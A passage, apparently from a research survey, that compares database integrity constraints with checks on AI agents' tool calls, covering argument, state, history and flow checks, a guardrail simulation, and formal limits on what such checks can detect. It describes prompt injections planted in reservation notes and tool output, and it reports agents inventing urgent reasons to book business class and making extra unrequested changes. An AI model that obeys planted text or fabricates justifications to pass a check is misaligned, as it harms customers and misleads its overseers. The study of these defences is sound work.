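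Most of the gain in recall over the rule-based tool NADEEF, from 9% to 69% on Beers and from 10% to 81% on Movies, probably did not come from errors that satisfy every rule. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, examined the errors in public versions of these data sets. Those in Beers are percent signs after alcohol values and states appended to city names. Movies merges data from two film websites, and many of its errors are values in the other site's format, such as a title in place of an identifier or "2012 2013 2014" in place of a year. A well-written pattern could catch many of these.

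False departure times in the Flights dataset are usually plausible. The language model found 59% of the errors in this dataset, while rules that compare websites found 93%, but with less than half the model's precision.

Rayyan has a different problem. In the public copy that Yang and colleagues checked, 722 of the 948 listed errors are dates whose "correct" versions follow a faulty spreadsheet conversion that turns 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. When they compared 44 of these dates with PubMed, an index of medical articles, the date marked wrong had the right year in 42 cases, and the date marked correct had the wrong year in 43. A tool that reproduces the spreadsheet fault therefore scores well on this copy. *TabClean* (2026) has a language model write reusable cleaning programs, and 94% of its credited repairs on Rayyan were these date conversions. *ZeroED* lists over three times as many errors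 for Rayyan, so the problem may affect its scores less.

In other recent tests, language models did not clearly outperform fixed programs. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) planted errors in financial, clinical and environmental data and compared a fixed profiling program with five set-ups of a language-model agent. The fixed program had the highest F1 score, 0.56. The best agent scored 0.42, even though it could run checks and look up evidence in a document collection. Planted errors probably favour the fixed program, since many kinds show up in simple column statistics.

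Language models are also less consistent than constraints, which give the same result whatever the order of the rows. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find every row with a planted error that could change the answer to a question, then moved those rows around in the table. GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant rows in 44% of trials when they were near the top and 61% when they were near the bottom. For Qwen Plus, the figures were 61% and 73%. Spreading the faulty rows out made all three models worse.

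### Errors about famous and unknown things

Yang and colleagues measured how much a model's general knowledge contributes to its repairs. They replaced the real names in the hospital and film tables with invented ones, keeping the errors in the same positions. The new names should matter little if the model repairs errors using evidence in the table, but repairs should fail if it relies on facts learned in training.

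The tests covered eight models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The commercial models ran with reasoning off or set to low. In the film table, 379 errors were in columns that identify the film or its makers. DeepSeek repaired 97 of them, or 26%, with a precision of about 60% (calculated from its F1 score). When the table used invented names made of English words, it repaired 11. It recovered 78 of 190 film identifiers for real films and none for invented ones, because nothing in the table links an invented title to its identifier.

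Some of the decline has a different cause. In the rows with three years in one cell, the middle year was correct 88% of the time. DeepSeek chose the right year for 91% of the real films but only 18% of the films with invented names, although the year cells were identical.

Detecting an error depends less on familiar names than correcting it does. When made-up syllables replaced the names in the hospital table, DeepSeek's F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.16 for repairing errors and from 1.00 to 0.73 for detecting them. The detection score is the closer comparison for a check on a tool call, which only has to detect an error. But all except one of the hospital errors replace letters or digits with an "x", which is visible in the cell itself.

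In another experiment, they used wrong values that look entirely normal. They gave 57 well-known films the wrong director, such as Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, and told the models to clean the table without changing correct cells. The four commercial models replaced between 68% and 100% of these directors with the real ones. When the films' names were replaced with invented ones, the models sometimes changed the director, but never to the real film's director. The models also did much worse on less famous facts. None restored more than 4% of the altered hospital cities or 14% of the altered brewery cities, even though the test counted only places that the model had correctly located when asked directly.

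Yang and colleagues were testing whether a model preserves the data it receives, so they treat the assigned directors as correct and every replacement as damage. When prompted to trust the table over outside knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol replaced none of the directors, but Qwen3.8-Max still replaced 40%. A model can thus use the same knowledge to catch a false value about a famous film and to overwrite a correct value in a table with its own conventions. That knowledge is also little help with a private fact, such as which of two trips a customer wants to cancel.

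### A second source for the same fact

For private facts, the evidence has to come from a separate record of the same case. *Towards Cross-Modal Error Detection with Tables and Images* (Ovcharenko and Schelter, 2025) tested this with product photos. It opens with a real Amazon listing that describes a LEGO tree house as suitable for four-month-old babies. Four months is a valid age for a toy, and only the photo of the box, marked 16+, shows that the listed age is wrong.

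In their experiment, they changed one value in half the rows of four product tables, always to another value from the same column. If a blue shirt became red, they also changed "blue" to "red" in the product title, so that no other cell would reveal the error. These errors are synthetic, but they resemble a valid reservation id for the wrong trip more closely than the others do. The photo can reveal the wrong color, just as the conversation can reveal the wrong trip.

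Because half the rows were wrong, flagging rows at random would give 50% precision. Raha, which uses only the table, had lower precision than that on all four data sets and found between 7% and 29% of the errors. The next table shows DataScope, a stronger method that estimates how much each row would help or harm a model trained on it, then flags the harmful rows.

| Data set | Table only: precision | Table only: recall | Photo only: precision | Photo only: recall |
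|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 37% | 78% | 82% | 96% |
| Baby products | 55% | 74% | 81% | 96% |
| Sports | 42% | 66% | 67% | 74% |
| Fashion, large version | 37% | 81% | 53% | 96% |

"Photo only" means the method predicts what the table should contain from the photo alone. Random flagging would have 50% precision. With the table alone, the method's precision is below that on three data sets and only slightly above it on the fourth, baby products. With photos, it finds most of the errors, and on the three smaller data sets most of its flags are right. On the large fashion table, its precision is barely above chance. A different method that used both the table and the photos reached 80% precision and 71% recall there.

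The precision figures depend on the unusually high error rate. In the smaller fashion table, the photo method wrongly flagged about 21% of the correct rows. If 4% of rows were wrong instead of half, the same method would still find 96% of the errors, but only about one flag in six would be right.

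## What each kind of check on a tool call can see

A check on a tool call needs something to compare the call with, and the four kinds of structural check differ in what they read. An argument check reads only the call. A state check also reads the database, a history check also reads the log of earlier calls, and a flow check also traces where each value in the call came from.

Hong and colleagues list six mechanisms for enforcing an agent's rules in code. Four of them correspond roughly to these kinds of check.

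| Check | What it reads | Nearest database constraint | Mechanism | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | The call | Not-null, allowed values, or a denial constraint within one row | Schema constraint | Reject output that fits no airline tool |
| State | The call and the database | Foreign key, or a denial constraint across tables | API validation | The ticket must belong to the user |
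| History | The call and the log of earlier calls | Uniqueness, or a foreign key into the log | Temporal logic | No other tool runs before the user logs in |
| Flow | The call and the origin of its values | No close match | Information flow | Other passengers' data never reaches the agent |

API validation is the broadest of the six mechanisms because it covers any code that tests a call before the tool runs, whether or not that code reads the database. The remaining two are user confirmation and response templates. User confirmation adds new information that a history check can use. A response template fixes the wording of a message, such as the summary a customer sees after a cancellation. It can prevent a false statement about the cancellation, but it doesn't affect the cancellation itself.

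### Argument checks

The schema for `cancel_reservation` is a simple argument check, and code can add rules about amounts or combinations of fields. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger at most, and a reservation has at most five passengers, so no valid travel voucher exceeds $500:

```
argument_check(call):
    if call.arguments do not fit schema[call.tool]: refuse
    if call.tool is send_certificate and call.amount > 500: refuse
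    allow
```

A check that an amount is within a valid range stops an agent that enters 5000 instead of 500. It still allows a $300 voucher for a customer whose flight left on time, because 300 is a valid amount. Single-row constraints in a database have the same weakness.

Argument checks are more useful for tools that accept free text, because the text can show that something is wrong. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) search every string in a call for 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a database query followed by a command that deletes a table. Their program blocked all 48 attacks in a test set they assembled themselves. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary queries with an "or" in the search condition, which attackers also use. Most arguments of the airline tools are ids, dates and amounts, which are unlikely to contain such patterns.

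Requiring the agent to state a reason doesn't help much either. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a company's travel rules, which allow business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. The agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class. A check that only required a filled-in "reason" field would have let those bookings through.

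### State checks

A state check can look up the reservation that a call refers to, and usually also reads the clock. The airline's cancellation rules then take only a few lines, where `session.user_id` is the id of the customer who has logged in:

```
state_check(call):
    r = reservations[call.reservation_id]
    if r does not exist: refuse
    if r.user_id != session.user_id: refuse
    if any flight in r has departed: refuse
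    if now - r.created_at <= 24 hours: allow
    if the airline cancelled a flight in r: allow
    if r.cabin is business or r.insurance is yes: allow
    refuse
```

The check that the reservation exists is a foreign key constraint. The other lines are denial constraints that combine the call with the reservation and flight tables.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi et al., 2026) includes a test run in which a similar check worked. A simulated customer, Amelia Rossi, demanded a refund for a basic economy trip from Miami to Phoenix that she had booked four days earlier without insurance. The agent looked up the reservation, which showed all of this, and called `cancel_reservation` anyway. The check blocked the call because none of the conditions for cancelling held. Its error message also suggested adding insurance first "if eligible", although the policy forbids adding insurance after booking.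 Rossi then asked to add insurance, and the agent correctly refused.

The code above would let an insured customer cancel because her plans changed, even though her insurance covers only health and weather. The code can't catch this because her reason for cancelling is in the conversation, not the database. It would also let the agent cancel Mia Li's Los Angeles trip instead of her Denver trip, because both reservations meet every condition.

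The ownership test needs the user's id, but the original `cancel_reservation` tool takes only a reservation id, so it has nothing to compare with the owner. Hong and colleagues added a user id to the call and extended five other tools in a similar way. If the model supplies that id, it can copy the owner's id from the reservation it has just read, and the test passes even when the user doesn't own the booking. Taking the id from the login avoids this.

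Such mistakes are common in small models. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, ran five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench's airline, shop and telecom tasks. They wrote the checks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The checks stopped 1,702 calls, and 268 of these acted on something that the customer did not own. Another 313 broke an outright prohibition, mostly one of the airline's rules on cancellations, flight changes, bookings and compensation. (A call can break several rules, so the categories overlap.)

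A state check also needs a policy for missing facts. In Uddin and colleagues' system, the check reads a ledger of the records the agent has looked up so far, rather than the database itself. If a rule requires explicit evidence and the ledger lacks it, the check sends the call back to the model. Otherwise, it treats a missing record as no violation. Sankar and colleagues' check reads the live database and refuses any call for which a needed fact is missing or malformed. This approach should miss fewer harmful calls but refuse legitimate ones whenever the records have gaps. In both systems, the rule applies to what the system has recorded, as Reiter argued for databases. If the airline has cancelled a flight but nobody has updated its status, a correct rule refuses a customer who is entitled to a refund.

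### History checks and call budgets

The log of earlier calls allows rules about order and number. The following check requires the agent to look at a reservation before cancelling it, and allows one voucher per customer:

```
history_check(call, log):
    if call.tool is cancel_reservation:
        if log has no lookup of call.reservation_id: refuse
    if call.tool is send_certificate:
        if log has a voucher for call.user_id: refuse
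    allow
```

If we treat the log as a table, the lookup rule is a foreign key constraint, because each cancellation must have a matching row among the lookups. The voucher rule is a uniqueness constraint. It is also the simplest case of a call budget, a limit on how many calls of a given type an agent may make. AEGIS, for example, limits each agent to 100 requests a minute.

The voucher rule stops an agent from paying twice for the same complaint. It doesn't check whether a voucher is deserved, so the first voucher passes even if the airline owes nothing, and a customer with two cancelled trips can't get the second voucher she is due. A budget does limit the damage. With one voucher per customer and at most $500 per voucher, a faulty agent can give each customer no more than $500, as long as the log covers all conversations.

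Rules about order need a scope. In the travel rules that Anand and colleagues use, an agent must check the distance between two cities before booking a trip between them. They write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

$$\neg\,\text{book}(x,y)\;\,\mathbf{W}\;\,\text{checked}(x,y)$$

**W** means "weak until". The agent may not book from *x* to *y* until it has checked that route, and if it never checks, it may never book. The monitor tracks each pair of cities separately, so checking Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Sankar and colleagues use three operators that refer to the past. One requires that an event happened earlier, another that a condition held at the last relevant event, and the third that a condition has held continuously since some event, such as a login.

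In the tests, 411 of the stopped calls came too early, mostly because the agent hadn't yet identified the customer or read the record it was about to change. Of those calls, 164 broke no rules except two that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

A lookup in the log proves that the agent received a record, but not that it used the record correctly. In the Denver case, an agent that has looked up both of Li's trips can cancel either one.

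The rules described so far react to calls, but an agent can also do harm by failing to make one. If it promises a customer a refund and ends the conversation without issuing it, there is no call to block. Anand and colleagues handle this by treating the end of a task as a call. Their monitor keeps a list of open duties, such as a booking the customer requested, and blocks the agent from finishing until it has fulfilled them. Uddin and colleagues' checks have no such rule, and 70% of the failures in their error analysis were required actions the agent had left out.

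### Turning consent into a record

The airline's policy requires an explicit yes from the customer, but a structural check can't interpret the conversation that contains it. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts about two-thirds of the airline's requirements as depending on the conversation or on earlier lookups. It also points out that PCAS, an earlier checking system, searches messages for keywords to detect consent, which fails when customers phrase things differently. A search for "yes" would also accept "yes, I see it, but that's the wrong trip".

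Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation matters by hiding it from a language model judge that approves or rejects each pending call. The judge could still read the policy and the agent's tool calls. In 104 runs where the correct outcome was a change to a booking, it let no change through. With the conversation restored, 26% of those runs succeeded. So using a more capable check doesn't make up for missing evidence.

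Hong and colleagues suggest that the software should ask for confirmation itself. The program displays a fixed summary of the pending call with a button, and stores the customer's click:

```
before a call that changes a booking:
    show a summary built from the call's own arguments
    if the customer clicks "Confirm":
        store (call, database version, unused)

confirmation_check(call):
    if no unused confirmation matches the call and database version: refuse
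    mark the confirmation as used
    allow
```

This is a history check, since the click is an earlier event in the log. In Sankar and colleagues' design, each confirmation works only once, for one exact call and one version of the relevant data, so the agent can't reuse approval of one change for a different change, or for the same change after the price has changed. Of the calls their checks stopped, 338 were changes without a confirmation.

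The button can also prevent the Denver mistake. The summary comes from the call rather than the agent's description, so Li would read "Cancel JK9O19 to Los Angeles" and could decline. The program still has no data on which trip she wants to keep, so it relies on her to catch the error. If she clicks without reading, as the simulated customer did with the wrong lamp, the log contains a valid confirmation and the call goes through.

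### Flow checks

A flow check concerns the origin of the values in a call. The harness labels each piece of text that the model receives with its source, and an argument copied from that text inherits the label:

```
flow_check(call):
    for each argument in call:
        if origins(argument) includes outside text: refuse
    allow
```

Suppose the airline lets travel agencies attach notes to reservations. A dishonest agency writes in a note that staff have approved a $400 voucher, and the AI agent calls `send_certificate` with that amount. The amount is below the cap, and the customer exists and hasn't received a voucher before. The flow check refuses the call because the amount came from the note.

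If the note instead says that the customer wants to cancel, the agent may call `cancel_reservation` with an id from the airline's database. The call passes because every argument has an acceptable origin, even though the note influenced which tool the agent called.

No program can reliably trace which input led a language model to a particular word, so a stricter check could treat everything the model writes after reading a note as coming from the note. But it would then also refuse a cancellation that the customer had asked for. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such implicit flows make strict enforcement difficult. In their airline example, the check acts earlier and keeps other passengers' data away from the agent, so the agent has none to leak.

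Ordinary database constraints can't really check where a value came from, because a table stores values without their origins. The closest equivalent is a foreign key. Uddin and colleagues require that any flight in a reservation update come from an earlier search result, which blocks invented flight numbers. The check still allows a flight from the search results that leaves at a time the customer has ruled out.

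A check can stop some attacks planted in outside text without tracing where the data in a call came from. Sankar and colleagues describe a shop agent that reads planted text in a tool's output. The text claims the customer has already approved a charge and names an attacker's gift card for the payment. Their system refuses the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the log has no confirmation. The system never counts text in a tool's output as evidence of consent.

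### A simulation of five levels of strictness

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) measured the effect of adding these checks one after another. In its simulation, a program replayed scripted tool calls, such as file edits, software builds and web requests, without using a language model. The program altered 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid. Some altered calls pointed to files outside the project folder, and others contained destructive commands or sent data to unapproved websites. The program also made tools fail at random, with three settings ranging from no faults to many.

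Five groups of tasks, five levels of strictness, three fault settings and three random seeds gave 225 runs, or 45 at each level.

| Level | What it adds | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls refused | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | No checks | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| P1 | Schema validation | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| P2 | Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| P3 | Argument rules, call and cost budgets | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
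| P4 | Human approval of risky calls, removal of secrets from outputs | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Schema validation alone prevented none of the injected misuse. A path to someone's private key is a string like any other path, so it fits the schema, and file tools have to be on the allowed list because the tasks need them. The result is still a little surprising because the injected misuse also included time limits of the wrong type, which a schema should reject, and Sigdel and Baral don't explain why it didn't.

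Nearly all the improvement came at P3, which introduced argument rules and budgets together, so the study can't separate their effects. Budgets clearly reduced repetition. The number of calls fell from 3.8 times the necessary minimum with no checks to 1.7 times at P3. Adding human approval raised prevention by another eight points, but with so few runs the difference was not statistically significant.

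Task completion fell from 16 of 45 runs to 6 at P3 and 3 at P4. The drop would probably be smaller for a real agent, because a language model can respond to a refusal by trying a permitted alternative, which a script can't do. Hong and colleagues tested real models and found no loss of task success.

The prevention figures are probably too high, because Sigdel and Baral's sample policy forbids three patterns of shell command and their program injects misuse with the same three patterns. BART's planted data errors have the same problem. The high rate of misuse in Sigdel and Baral's simulation also makes the refusals look more accurate than they would be in practice. The P4 figures imply that about 72% of refusals are correct if 20% of calls are unsafe, but only about 9% if 1% are. The simulation is small, and its more reliable result is the order of the levels: rules about values and budgets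 mattered, but schemas and tool lists didn't.

### How far the comparison with data errors holds

The main lesson from databases is that catching a plausible false value requires a second record, and this applies to tool calls too. A login id makes an ownership check possible, just as MIT's extra address table made new constraints possible. In both cases, the new record helps only if the errors that occur involve it.

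Most errors in the MIT data, though, were formatting mistakes, which current models rarely make in tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot AI's own service recorded no schema errors in 1,286 tool calls by its 2025 model Kimi K2. Moonshot uses constrained decoding, which prevents a model from writing a call to a tool that the request doesn't offer. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, lacked this feature, and 318 of 1,325 calls on it failed validation even after several bug fixes. Sankar and colleagues' small models also made 551 invalid calls, but nearly all were attempts by telecom agents to use tools on the customer's own phone, which only the customer can operate.

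The remaining errors are mostly wrong values. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to write test scenarios with tool calls. Among 360 cases with faulty arguments, the main fault was an inaccurate value in 223 and a wrong format or type in 66. Schemas may even turn malformed calls into well-formed but unhelpful ones. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026), Sigdel and Baral gave a very small model eight software-debugging tasks and described the tools either in prose or as schemas. With schemas, malformed calls fell from 5.4 to 3.7 on average, while well-formed calls that didn't help with the task rose from 0.9 to 3.0. The model solved no task under either condition, so this is weak evidence about better models.

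Wrong values in valid calls damage results. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the runs where every call then executed without an error message, it rose by 45 percentage points. Tool calls therefore resemble the Animal data more than the MIT data, so argument checks alone should have a recall below one half, the average for constraints on real tables.

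An agent's error is also often a whole action that it should not have taken, whereas most data errors are wrong cells in a row that belongs in the table. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares an airline agent's changes with those in the answer key. The agent made at least one wrong change in 54 of 100 runs. In 35 of those it only made extra changes, in 9 it called the right tools with wrong arguments, and in 10 it did both. Like Date's nonexistent supplier in Rome, an extra cancellation should not be in the database at all.

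A check on a tool call must also decide before the call runs, using only what the system has recorded by then, whereas a program that cleans a table can compare each row with all the others, including rows that arrived later. If Li writes a minute later that she meant the other trip, the log then contains a contradiction, but her reservation is already gone. Data errors also don't adapt to the rules, while an agent trained under a set of checks, or an attacker who studies them, may shift towards harmful calls that pass.

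Finally, it is often unclear which actions were harmful. People disagree about the standard for agents, whereas a database cell usually has a correct value. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 49 had no stated requirements. In one benchmark, an agent should always ask before sharing private information, while in another it should judge whether the social context makes sharing appropriate. In a third, it should answer one question about whether a sales lead is qualified but refuse a nearly identical one as a breach of privacy.

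Even where a correct answer exists, the labels can be wrong. Gurram found that the stored answer key contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. In another test, a rule-based validator disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 runs. The tool records supported the validator in 16 of these and the annotators in none. In four of the 18, the agent had rightly declined to act, for example because a calendar slot was already taken. The annotators had marked these runs as failures because the reference answer was written as if the action had gone ahead. Under those labels, blocking the double-booking would have counted as a false block.

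## When no check can tell a safe call from a harmful one

Every check's result depends only on a limited set of recorded facts, called its observation. For an argument check, the observation is just the call. If a harmless case and a harmful case have the same observation, the check gives the same result for both, so it either allows the harmful call or blocks the harmless one.

Let a case *x* be a call together with everything around it, including what the customer wants, and let *o(x)* be the part that the check reads. A check is then a function *c* that turns an observation into "allow" or "refuse". For any harmless case *x* and harmful case *y*,

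$$o(x)=o(y)\;\Rightarrow\;c(o(x))=c(o(y))$$

Mia Li's two trips show how a safe call and a harmful one can look identical to a check. The call to cancel JK9O19, both reservations and the logged yes are the same whether she asked to cancel her Los Angeles trip or her Denver trip. The call is right in one case and wrong in the other, so no program that reads only these, however sophisticated, can reliably decide both cases correctly. Deciding at random doesn't help, because the program would refuse both calls with the same probability.

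### What it means for a rule to express a harm

A harm shouldn't count as expressible just because some rule refuses all the harmful calls and allows the rest. A programmer can write such a rule for any finite set of calls by listing the harmful ones. A rule that refuses calls number 17, 203 and 4,118 in last year's log may have perfect precision and recall on that log, but it won't stop any future harmful calls.

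A useful definition therefore has to specify what the check reads, what language its rules are written in, and how large they can be. A type of harm is expressible under these limits if some rule that meets them separates harmful from harmless calls in cases the rule's author has not seen. The definition can require perfect separation, or it can set a minimum recall and a maximum rate of false blocks.

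The rule language matters because JSON Schema, for example, can't subtract one date from another, so it can't express the airline's 24-hour rule even if the call contains both dates. One line of Python can. The size limit and the new cases exclude checks that only list known answers. A schema could list all 2,000 reservation ids as allowed values and give the same results as a database lookup until someone makes a new booking.

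A better language or a more patient programmer can overcome a weak set of rules. When the observations are equal, only more information helps.

### The best recall without false blocks

Group all cases by observation, and let *h(o)* and *g(o)* be the numbers of harmful and harmless cases that give observation *o*. A check that never blocks a harmless call can refuse only observations with *g(o)* = 0. Its best possible recall is

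$$R_0=\frac{\sum_{o:\,g(o)=0}h(o)}{\sum_{o}h(o)}$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent tries to send 1,000 emails, of which 100 are harmful. Forty of the harmful emails go to addresses that no legitimate email uses. The check can't distinguish the other 60 from 300 of the legitimate emails, but it can distinguish the remaining 600 legitimate emails from all the harmful ones. Blocking only the 40 gives 40% recall with no false blocks. To catch all 100, the check must also block the 300 legitimate emails that look the same to it, which lowers precision to 100/400, or 25%, and blocks a third of all legitimate emails.

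Refusing the mixed group is worthwhile only if one harmful email does more damage than blocking five legitimate ones. If the group contains several different observations, the check should first refuse those with the highest share of harmful emails.

More information can separate harmful calls from safe ones in the mixed group. In the table, which continues the invented example, the customer database shows that 20 emails send one customer's record to another. The log shows that 15 repeat an email already sent, and the conversation shows that the user had asked the agent not to send 20. Each source also shows that some emails are legitimate.

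| What the check reads | Harmful emails it can separate | Still mixed together | Best recall with no false blocks | Precision if it catches all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email | 40 | 60 harmful, 300 legitimate | 40% | 25% |
| Also the customer database | 60 | 40 harmful, 200 legitimate | 60% | 33% |
| Also the log | 75 | 25 harmful, 100 legitimate | 75% | 50% |
| Also the conversation | 95 | 5 harmful, 25 legitimate | 95% | 80% |

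The last row assumes a reader that understands the conversation perfectly, which no structural check does.

Extra information never lowers the best possible recall, because it only splits groups into smaller ones. But too much detail brings back the problem of lists. If the observation includes the exact second an email was sent, almost no two emails have the same observation, and the formula gives nearly 100% for any log. The result is meaningful only if the same observations will recur in new cases.

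### A judge without the conversation

Kang and colleagues prove a version of this argument for checks that return a score instead of a decision. Let *A* be the pending call, *H* the conversation and earlier tool results, and *Y* equal 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Write *p(H,A)* for the probability that the call complies, given all of this. A check that reads only the call returns a score *g(A)* between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared difference between the score and *Y*. The smallest average error such a check can reach is

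$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(H,A)\,(1-p(H,A))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big]$$

The term with *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The variance term is the uncertainty added by ignoring the history, and it is zero only if every history that leads to the same call gives the same probability of compliance.

Suppose the missing context would settle every case in the email example, so only the variance term remains. The best score for an email in the mixed group is 300/360, or 5/6. With that score, the average squared error is 5/36 in that group, or 0.05 over all 1,000 emails.

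Kang and colleagues describe the theorem as a standard result. It sets a limit on checks that lack the history but doesn't imply that a model with the history will judge correctly.

Their experiment with the hidden conversation fits the theorem. They ran each task four times, with GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the judge. The judge that couldn't read the conversation let no booking change through. With this judge, the agent got 95 of the 96 runs right on tasks where it should refuse the customer, compared with 92 when the judge could read the conversation. The judge without the conversation would therefore have looked better in a test with only forbidden requests.

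This judge could not distinguish bookings the customer had confirmed from those she hadn't, so it had to err by either blocking approved changes or allowing unapproved ones. The policy requires confirmation, and the judge found none. A more lenient prompt would probably have let some changes through, but the judge still could not have identified which ones the customer had approved.

### Harmless twins of harmful tasks

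How much this matters in practice depends on how often harmful actions have harmless counterparts. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks for agents, in categories such as fraud and harassment, and a harmless rewrite of each on the same topic. The harmless versions were meant to measure whether a model could do the work without its refusals getting in the way. In one harmful task, the agent looks for a passport forger on the dark web and orders a passport by email, while in the harmless version it emails a consular office to report a lost passport.

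They print the full tool lists for three other pairs:

| Harmful task | Harmless task | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten a man by email and on social media, and publish his home address | Thank him by email and praise his work on social media | The same six |
| Write a website for selling illegal drugs and find a host for it | Write a website for selling handmade crafts and find a host for it | The same four |
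| Take a video from a bestiality site on the dark web and upload it under an innocent title | Upload an educational video about horses | Four of five the same |

A check that reads only tool names cannot separate the first two pairs. It could separate the video pair by banning the dark-web search tool, but the ban would also interfere with the harmless crafts task, which lists the same tool.

The calls themselves match less closely than the lists do. An argument check could search the social media posts for the man's home address and block its publication. The threatening email is harder to catch because it goes to the same address as the thank-you email and differs only in its text. For the drug website, none of the four tools publishes anything, and the harmful page is in the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover.

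*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested a checking system on 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks from this collection. The system combines nine fixed rules, a search for sensitive arguments and a small statistical risk score. It received the list of tools for each task but not the prompt. It flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and 120 of the harmless ones (70% recall and 51% precision). Flagging tasks at random would have given 50% precision, and the fixed rules alone did as well as the full system.

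This result is a fair measure of what tool lists reveal, but a check on real calls would have more information, such as recipients and file names.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses more closely matched pairs of requests, in which both contain the same web address. One asks for a summary of the page, and the other asks the agent to use the page for something harmful. If the agent opens that address, the call is the same in both cases, and the harm comes later, in its answer.

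When a safe call and a harmful one look the same to a check, the user's request usually shows which is which. *Lumen-bench* (2026) has 110 pairs of harmless and harmful tasks that share a type of operation, though not every detail. In one pair, the harmless task is to pay an authorised invoice and the harmful one is to request a bribe. Gemini-3.1-Pro completed all 110 harmless tasks and made no harmful call in their counterparts, so a model that reads the request can tell them apart. But in the 2,733 cases where a model completed the harmless task, it also carried out the harmful one 271 times, or about 10%.

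### Free text

A check can observe a difference between the threatening email and the thank-you email because their words differ. But we have no short rule that separates threats from praise in new messages. A list of forbidden words misses a politely worded threat and blocks a victim's complaint that quotes a threat containing those words.

AgentHarm's grading code has the same problem. For the passport task, fixed code tests whether the agent called the three expected tools in the right order and emailed the forger's address. The grading code calls a language model to decide whether the email asks for a passport.

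Shell commands are also free text, and an agent can achieve the same effect in many ways. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) points out that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending one, including those hidden deep in the system. An agent barred from using the delete command `rm` can still delete files with a Python script. The call may then read `python cleanup.py`, which doesn't show that the script deletes anything.

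A check could read the script, but no program can decide, for every possible script, whether running it will ever delete a file. This follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936. A cautious check can refuse any script it can't analyse, but it will then block more safe ones.

Even a clear command can be safe in one case and harmful in another. `rm -r results` may remove temporary files or the only copy of a month's measurements. A state check can separate some of these cases by looking for a backup, but it can't determine whether the user still needs files that have no backup.

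### Harm spread over several calls

Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but the two together can leak the file. Schneider's paper contains a small monitor for this case:

```
state = no_file_read
on read_file: state = file_read
on send_message, if state is file_read: refuse
```

This rule is a history check that records only whether the agent has read a file. It stops every leak in which the agent reads a file and then sends a message, provided it covers every way of doing either. It also blocks harmless sequences, such as reading a lunch menu and then emailing an order.

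False blocks of this kind are hard to avoid. Whether information flows from a file into a message depends on what the message would have contained if the file had been different. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, but the monitor observes only the current one. Schneider concludes that such monitors can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, which may also forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case, a monitor that forbids everything satisfies any rule against bad actions, like the judge that approved no bookings.

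When the dangerous combination is known in advance, a log can catch harm that checking each turn alone misses. Hossain and colleagues wrote 120 sessions, 95 of which become harmful over several turns, for example because the agent gradually gains more permissions. When their system considered each turn alone, it caught none of the 95 decisive turns. They then had it track which sensitive items had been exposed, which permissions the agent had gained, how often the agent had tried something unsafe, and the total cost. With that record, it caught all 95 and stopped none of the 25 legitimate sessions.

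So the failures in these sessions came from the missing record, not the rules. It is much less clear how often the memory would work on real agents, because the same researchers designed both the memory and the sessions. With only 25 legitimate sessions, the result is also compatible with a false-block rate of up to about 14%.

A log helps less with combinations that nobody thought of. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate software through its screens, on everyday hazards such as allergies and drug interactions. Each hazard arises from two facts that are harmless separately, and each task has a harmless version in which one fact is different. For instance, ordering a peanut dessert is harmless unless another screen mentions a guest's allergy. A rule can check the two facts together if both are in database fields, but someone has to write a separate rule for each kind of hazard.

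*AgentHazard* (2026) has longer tasks, in which a harmful goal emerges only from a series of plausible steps. A user can also evade a history check by splitting the steps across several sessions, so that no single log contains the whole pattern.

### Harm by omission

An agent that promises a refund and never pays it makes no harmful call. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A missing refund has no such point, because the agent could always pay at the next step.

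In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can then forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing. Anand and colleagues use a rule that keeps an agent from finishing a task while duties are open, and it has the same limit. The rule can stop the agent from closing the case before the refund, but it can't make the agent issue one. The agent may keep doing other things until it runs out of steps.

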